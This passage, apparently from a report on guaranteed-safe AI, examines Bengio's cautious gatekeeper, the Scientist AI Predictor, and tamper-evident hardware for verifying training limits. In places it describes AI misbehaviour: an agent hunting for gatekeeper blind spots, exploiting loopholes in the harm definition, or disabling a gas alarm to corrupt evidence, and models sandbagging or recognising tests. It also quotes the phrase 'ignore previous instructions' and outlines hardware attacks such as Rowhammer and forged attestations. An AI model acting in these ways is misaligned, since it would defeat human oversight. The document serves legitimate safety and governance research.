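The number of theories makes a much bigger difference. If the gatekeeper started with a million equally likely theories, 99 per cent confidence would require an α below one in 100 million, so a theory with about that probability could block an action. Ordinary data might also never rule out some theories. For example, runs without an explosion at the present temperature are no evidence against a theory that predicts one only at higher temperatures. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate which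 actions are harmless.

### An exploding slot machine

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a random selection from ten possible features, and a hidden random pattern determined which features paid. An arm's payout varied randomly around an average of one unit for each of its paying features. If a single payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded. They set the limit near the average payout of a typical game's best arm, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous.

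The AI started by treating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely. After each payout it updated their probabilities, and it favoured arms it expected to pay well. A game lasted at most 25 turns and ended early if the machine exploded or the gatekeeper rejected every arm. The researchers compared four kinds of gatekeeper over 10,000 games at various risk thresholds.

One gatekeeper had unfair access to the hidden pattern. It prevented almost all explosions when the threshold was low enough, but still allowed many at a threshold of 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion overall.

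The averaging gatekeeper prevented every explosion at low thresholds and allowed frequent ones at higher thresholds. The cautious gatekeeper's performance depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, which kept both explosions and winnings low. With α near 1, it rejected very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like the averaging gatekeeper, sometimes with more explosions and smaller winnings, and sometimes the reverse. The version for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as restrictive as the cautious gatekeeper with a low α.

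With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. The cautious gatekeeper therefore probably had no guarantee at the settings that left the AI much freedom. A gatekeeper with a large α usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding.

The experiment gives no reason to prefer caution to averaging, but its design favoured averaging. The researchers drew the hidden pattern from the same distribution that the AI started with, so the averages were correct. Engineers in a real plant may start with badly wrong probabilities. The theorem still holds in that case if the true theory's starting probability is high enough for the chosen α, whereas an average can be far too low. A test with a misleading starting distribution would be more informative.

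### From the theorem to Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Because a computer cannot list every theory about the real world, Scientist AI would learn to generate theories and use them to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own. It would check the actions of other AI systems, help scientists with research and help AI researchers build more capable systems safely.

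Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, though LawZero describes this as a commitment of up to that amount.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gives the most detailed design. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The training data distinguish claims from facts. For example, if a supplier claims that a chemical is stable, the data record only that the supplier said so. The Predictor has to estimate whether the chemical is stable, since that would be one explanation of the claim. This should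 teach it to explain human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it. Another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. People can then read these statements as the reasons for an answer.

Before releasing an answer, the gatekeeper uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the gatekeeper withholds the answer.

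This gatekeeper uses the Predictor's probabilities, which are averages over theories, in place of the cautious rule. Its designers allow for errors by choosing a conservative threshold, which limits how many times an action may multiply the odds of harm. If the plant's risk of an accident is normally 0.001, raising it to 0.021 multiplies the odds by about 21, so a limit of 2 would block the higher temperature. The same limit allows larger increases in risk when harm is already likely than when it is rare. An action that raised a risk from 0.3 to 0.4 would pass because it multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, although it adds 0.1 to the probability of harm instead of 0.02.

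LawZero has not yet reported a trained Scientist AI. The research on its website consists of conceptual papers and an experiment in which existing language models detected changes to their internal activity. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. The long-term plan, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is to train the whole system from scratch to approximate the right probabilities.

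### Whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor

A Predictor with hidden goals could deliberately underestimate harm. To prevent this, the 2026 design forbids any training signal that depends on what the Predictor's answers cause in the world. With such a signal, the Predictor could learn to make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

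The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small.

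Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a gatekeeper for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

This figure is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The caveat is important because neural networks often make related errors. A Predictor that underestimated the dangers of flattery could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and perhaps one Predictor in 100 would have that bias.

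They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

### If the true theory is missing

The cautious rule also fails if nobody has thought of the true theory. Suppose the real danger in the plant is a corroded valve, which is not part of either theory. The risk of raising the temperature might be 0.001 under both, and the gatekeeper would approve the increase. An unsound world model has the same weakness, though a list of a million theories is more likely to include the truth than a single model.

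The 2024 paper partly addresses the case where the true theory is missing from the candidates. If the observations are independent, the probabilities settle on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the data, and a theory can predict thousands of ordinary runs almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare run that ends in an explosion.

A more promising idea is to use partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk. A story about a corroded valve doesn't have to describe the rest of the plant. Bengio and his co-authors left deriving bounds from such theories to future work. In their 2026 theorem, they avoid the question by measuring safety against the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would calculate from the data. They acknowledge that the data may not be enough to reveal a hazard.

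### Estimates instead of exact probabilities

Even with the right theories, nobody can calculate all their probabilities exactly, so a neural network has to estimate them. The cautious rule depends on unlikely theories, which are the hardest to handle. If the network samples theories in proportion to their probabilities, it needs about 60 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding the runaway theory, but about 300 million for one with a probability of one in 100 million. The 2024 paper suggests training a network to find plausible, pessimistic theories quickly, but concedes that this is much harder than estimating the probabilities alone.

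Bengio and colleagues reply that more computing power should bring Scientist AI closer to the right probabilities, because its training has a single best solution. They contrast this with evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception with more training. If they are right, Scientist AI has an advantage, but the convergence they describe applies to typical questions, and the Predictor may still be overconfident about rare ones.

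An AI agent trying to get past the gatekeeper would look for those rare questions. The 2026 theorem covers hidden goals in the Predictor but not deliberate attempts to fool it. The Predictor's creators expect some protection from the way they label data, since the words "ignore previous instructions" would reach it only as something that somebody wrote. That should help against crude tricks, but it would not stop an agent from finding a dangerous action that the Predictor mistakenly judges safe. Bengio thinks the gatekeeper must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He plans to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then seek the resources to train it at the scale of the leading models.

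### Defining harm

People still have to decide what counts as harm. In the 2026 design, they describe it in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each interpretation. "Serious injury", for instance, might or might not include a burn that heals in a week. This approach is more flexible than a formal specification that commits to one reading, but it cannot account for harms that the description leaves out.

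Bengio and his co-authors admit that a definition that withstood an AI's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because only the gatekeeper uses it and the Predictor does not try to satisfy it. This is a good answer for the Predictor, but an agent whose actions the gatekeeper checks may have goals of its own and could look for harmful actions that the definition misses.

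The agent could also interfere with the evidence of harm. Suppose it proposes to disconnect the plant's gas alarm. Under one theory, "harm" in the data means a gas leak, and under another it means that the alarm sounded. While the alarm works, the data fit both theories equally well. With a small enough α, the cautious rule very probably keeps both, so the gatekeeper refuses the request if tampering counts as harm under the gas-leak theory. The gatekeeper has to stop the first attempt, because once a leak goes unrecorded, the data will favour the wrong theory.

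### Whether it is a guarantee under the 2024 definition

The 2024 paper uses the three components of guaranteed safe AI. Its world model is the distribution over theories, its specification is the definition of harm, and its verifier compares the risk with a threshold. If a computer could calculate the probabilities exactly and the true theory were on the list, the cautious rule would give a sound bound on the risk of each action, except for a probability δ that the data are misleading. The rule would treat uncertainty about which plausible theory is true as Knightian, much as Dalrymple wants, by using the worst of them to assess the risk.

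A gatekeeper that used exact averages could also meet the definition, because a guarantee only has to hold relative to the world model. If the world model is the whole distribution, the risk of raising the plant's temperature is 0.021. But that guarantee would be only as accurate as the engineers' starting probabilities.

When a neural network replaces the exact calculation, Scientist AI could at best offer a converging estimate, the weakest kind of guarantee that the definition allows. This guarantee requires a proof that the method converges, but Bengio and his co-authors only assume that training approaches the right probabilities. Their theorem about dangerous Predictors does not provide the missing guarantee, because nobody can quantify C and R. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an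 absolute guarantee.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an alternative called Engineer AI, which would design devices and programs together with safety proofs that non-AI methods could check. Like Scientist AI, it would need a world model. LawZero's first guardrail may turn out to be a very good monitor for existing models. To count as guaranteed safe AI, it would also need a proven limit on the error in its estimates of harm, or at least a proof that the estimates converge.

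## Tamper-evident hardware and agreements between rivals

Every safeguard described so far runs on a computer, and its guarantee holds only if that computer works as intended. Even the proof of the seL4 kernel assumes correct hardware.

Real chips sometimes violate this assumption. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can change data in a memory chip without writing to it, by rapidly reading the neighbouring rows many thousands of times. A year later, engineers at Google used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program. A verified kernel's proof would still be valid, but it would not guarantee how the kernel behaves on such a chip, because it assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

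Someone can also sabotage a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a backdoor made of one hidden capacitor. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor, and the attacker gains access once the charge is high enough.

### Proofs that start from the parts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to hardware. Engineers would prove that each sensor, memory and processor meets its specification, even under a stated level of attack. They could then use those specifications as assumptions in a proof about a larger device, and combine devices into networks.

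The top level of this hierarchy is called a provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows an action. For example, an AI chip could need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. A regulator would issue tokens to approved projects and could shut a project down by withholding them.

No box can survive unlimited force, so a more realistic aim is to make sure nobody can open it unnoticed. Sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation, movement and electric fields would detect an intrusion, and the device would then erase its cryptographic keys, leaving a thief with a useless chip. However, a saboteur could disable the device by setting off its sensors.

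Redundancy helps against ordinary faults. If three processors each give a wrong answer once in 100 times, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

A majority vote therefore fails about three times in 10,000. This figure assumes that the processors fail independently, but if they share a design, an attacker can defeat all three with one flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests buying them from different manufacturers.

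Tegmark and Omohundro present provably compliant hardware, tamper detection and reliable sensors as challenge problems for other researchers to solve. The hardest part is the world model. Proving that an enclosure detects every physically possible attack requires describing all of those attacks, and Rowhammer shows how easily engineers can miss one. For now, the evidence that an enclosure is secure comes mainly from attempts to break into it.

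### Whether the proof describes this machine

Andrew Dickson argues that even a flawless proof would leave open the question "how do we know that the machine described by the proof is this machine". To be certain, a buyer might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees based on such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspection, and doubts that leading AI companies would agree to it.

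Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system. The usual method is attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
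3. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with that of the program in the proof. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

Attestation shows that something holding the chip's key has signed the right hash, but not that the circuits match their published design or that nobody has copied the key. Ammann accepts that people also need to trust the hardware, so her reply narrows Dickson's problem to one component but does not remove it. That still helps, because the component can be simple, open to examination and identical in a million machines.

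Present-day chips are a weak basis for such trust. In 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that let them forge attestations. Petrie and Aarne had noted in April of that year that Nvidia did not claim its protected mode was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. This weakness may be acceptable when a customer rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but in an agreement between rivals, the party being checked owns the building and can tamper with the chips undisturbed.

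### A sealed box with a second processor

Ammann's preferred remedy is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The concept comes from David Dalrymple, and ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, wrote the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". The processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, and signs statements about them. If somebody breaks the seal, the device wipes its signing key and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

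How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a state is promising. If the state only wants to prove what it has done, a seal that inspectors would later find broken is enough. If it is promising what it will do, the chip must stop working before anyone can remove the controls, because a state that has decided to leave the agreement no longer cares about being caught.

The rivals also need to trust the guarantee processor. Its design would be public, and each side could take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. If 1 per cent of the chips are doctored, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling suits a limit on computation, because a cheat needs thousands of doctored chips to gain much. It would be a poor defence where one doctored chip could do serious harm, as in a machine that makes DNA. It also works only if inspectors can recognise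 a doctored chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey which found that no single technique for verifying chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications). One of them runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, the data centre could reach the limit in 29 days.

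An electricity meter cannot show how much of a data centre's work is training, because the same chips also answer customers' questions. The operator could claim that 80 per cent of the work was for customers while using the whole building for training. It could also report one enormous training run as several small ones.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to count the operations that could have contributed to each piece of data. A guarantee processor on each chip's network connection keeps a log of how many operations every chip has contributed. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, the log goes with the data. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips in both logs, keeps the higher count.

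For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With the logs, A's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

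An operator could still evade the limit by stopping just below it, saving the partly trained model and loading it later as ordinary "data" for a new run. The guarantee processor therefore logs a hash of all incoming data. Unless an auditor confirms that the data is what the operator claims, it must wait before it can be used. With a three-month wait, training a model that needed 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and nine waits, or more than two years.

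At the end, the guarantee processor signs a certificate for the finished model. The rival state checks the signature and the total.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

The exact total could reveal how efficient a state's training methods are. A zero-knowledge proof can keep the total secret while showing that it is below the limit.

One standard method starts with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. To commit to a count x, a guarantee processor picks a random number r and publishes

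C = gˣ × hʳ,

where g and h are fixed public numbers. The random r hides x, and the arithmetic, which wraps round at a huge prime number, makes it infeasible to swap x for another count later. If three chips commit to 30, 40 and 20 units, anybody can multiply the commitments:

g³⁰ × g⁴⁰ × g²⁰ × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) = g⁹⁰ × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃).

The result is a commitment to 90, though only the operator knows the total. If the limit is 100, the operator must then prove that 100 minus the hidden total is not negative. It writes the difference in binary, commits to each digit, and proves that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which.

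The proof shows that the counts add up to less than the limit, but not that they are accurate. If a doctored chip performs 3,000 units and commits to 30, the proof is still valid. The guarantee processors could instead add up the counts inside their enclosures and sign only the statement "below the limit". This is simpler and nearly as good for rivals who already trust the processors. The mathematical proof is more useful when someone outside the enclosures has to combine counts from several sites.

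In principle, the operator could prove in zero knowledge that it carried out the whole training run as declared, without anyone having to trust the chips. Such a proof takes far more computing than the run itself, and it does not rule out a second, undeclared run on other chips in the same building.

### Watching the cables instead of the chips

Inspectors therefore still have to look for chips without enclosures. Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to make such chips less useful without needing a processor that both sides trust. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter would divide the light in the inspector's optical fibre, so the operator could confirm that nothing else was leaving through that fibre.

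The inspector later picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility and show that declared work produced it. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. The device also rewrites spare fields in the messages and changes their timing, since an operator could use either to smuggle information out.

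Random checks work well when a large share of the records is false, but less well when only a small amount of data is stolen. A single 100-gigabit cable can carry about 1,080 terabytes a day. A model with a trillion weights might be one terabyte, or roughly 0.1 per cent of a day's traffic. If the operator spread the transfer over 100 days, only about 0.001 per cent of the records would be false, and the inspector would need around 300,000 checks for the same confidence.

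The design makes it harder to extract the results of secret work, but it does not prevent the work. It also assumes somebody guards the building, because a person could carry the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. Replaying the declared work exactly is also difficult, because AI calculations do not always give identical results.

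### Chips in other buildings

A state could train its model outside its declared data centres, however good the evidence from those centres is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the weakest part of any agreement that relies on controlling hardware. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the special memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

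Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. One automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. It missed all four smaller sites, though four is a small sample and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 100 chips fits into a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could disguise a site with as many as 100,000 chips.

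How much a hidden site matters depends on where a ban on large training runs sets its limit. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

| Chips at the hidden site | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
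| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A site too small for satellites to find is unlikely to be able to break a training limit of 10²⁷ operations, but 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could break a limit of 10²⁴ within a month. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train equally dangerous models with fewer operations, so the limit will have to fall and will become easier to break in secret.

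### How close the hardware is

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention is far short of the full design, but it measures a chip's power use in detail, which helps check other evidence.

They estimate that a working version would cost between $10 million and $100 million to develop. Their figures for the separate parts add up to between about 40 and 90 person-years, before anyone combines them:

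- The enclosure needs two to ten.
- The guarantee processor needs 12 to 44, including a study of existing components.
- The system that records and checks each operation needs about 24.
- The software that decides whether a workload complies needs at least four, and ten more for sophisticated rules.

The cost is small compared with that of a large data centre, but time is a bigger problem. If engineers can add the parts to existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. If manufacturers have to build them into new chips, replacing the old chips at the leading companies could take nearly eight years. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 so that the hardware would be in the data centres now under construction.

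The computing needed for encryption looks acceptable. By one rough estimate, encrypting everything that an H100 exchanges with the wider network would take computing equal to about 0.5 per cent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting its much faster links to neighbouring chips would take 3 per cent. Cooling is a harder problem, because one modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and any opening for air or water could also let an attacker in.

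Nobody has publicly broken the best commercial enclosures, which protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could break them, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. An attack that takes a specialist laboratory a month per chip might be acceptable under a limit on computation, because a cheat would have to repeat it thousands of times. But extracting a key shared by all the chips would ruin the whole system.

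Commercial demand may pay for some of the work. Gekker and colleagues surveyed security experts, who ranked protected execution of AI models fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. Companies want both as protection against theft. Petrie and colleagues also counted on US export rules from January 2025 that required strong security in some foreign data centres, but four months later the US government announced that it was withdrawing the rules.

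ARIA's Scaling Trust programme supports related technology, though no project title on ARIA's *Funded projects* page mentions limits on training. The programme funds protected environments for AI agents and a Cambridge-led centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure. Another Cambridge project embeds watermarks in robots' movements, which could help with Dickson's problem if an observer could tell from a robot's motion which control program it was running. A theory team is studying "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. These projects may make attestation and proofs more practical, but they do not replace enclosures, inspectors or a search for hidden chips.

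### What rivals could agree on

Ammann argues that evidence from tamper-evident hardware, such as a count of operations, is a better basis for agreements than test results. If a company reports that its model failed to design a weapon in 1,000 tests, a rival would want to see the tests, the model and the training methods before believing it, and the company would not want to show them. A count of operations reveals much less. It also does not depend on how the model behaves, so a model that recognises tests cannot distort it.

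But a count of operations is also less informative. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations may be more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁶ if its developers had better algorithms or data. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt to dangerous development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Some are not yet ready for use, and few would produce anything like a proof.

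Hardware could also make tests more credible. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a sealed chip could certify that a particular model had taken a particular test and scored below an agreed level, without revealing the model to the testers or the test to the developer. This would stop a company from inventing the result or testing a different model, but not from training the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call preventing that a very difficult open problem.

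An agreement does not need perfect evidence to survive. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which states keep to an agreement if cheating gives them at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncontrolled development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is not much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation shows why. Give the agreement a value of 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Cheating is then worth

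0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is about the same as keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised the cheat's chance of winning to 95 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.28. Finding a hidden data centre quickly may therefore matter more than having an exact count from the declared ones.

Companies in the same country have an easier task because they can appoint an auditor or cloud provider they all trust, and a court can punish whoever lies. States have no such third party, so the expensive hardware is mainly for them. Ammann now doubts that states will agree on gatekeepers in time, and an agreement on training limits would face many of the same political obstacles.

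Dickson was right that guarantees about physical machines would need continuous inspection. The proposals by Petrie, Cankaya, Koopmanschap and their co-authors all involve some combination of seals, cameras, guards and inspectors. But states have accepted inspectors at nuclear sites, where the secrets are at least as sensitive. Cryptography could make inspections of data centres easier to accept, because inspectors could check the seals and cables without seeing the models.
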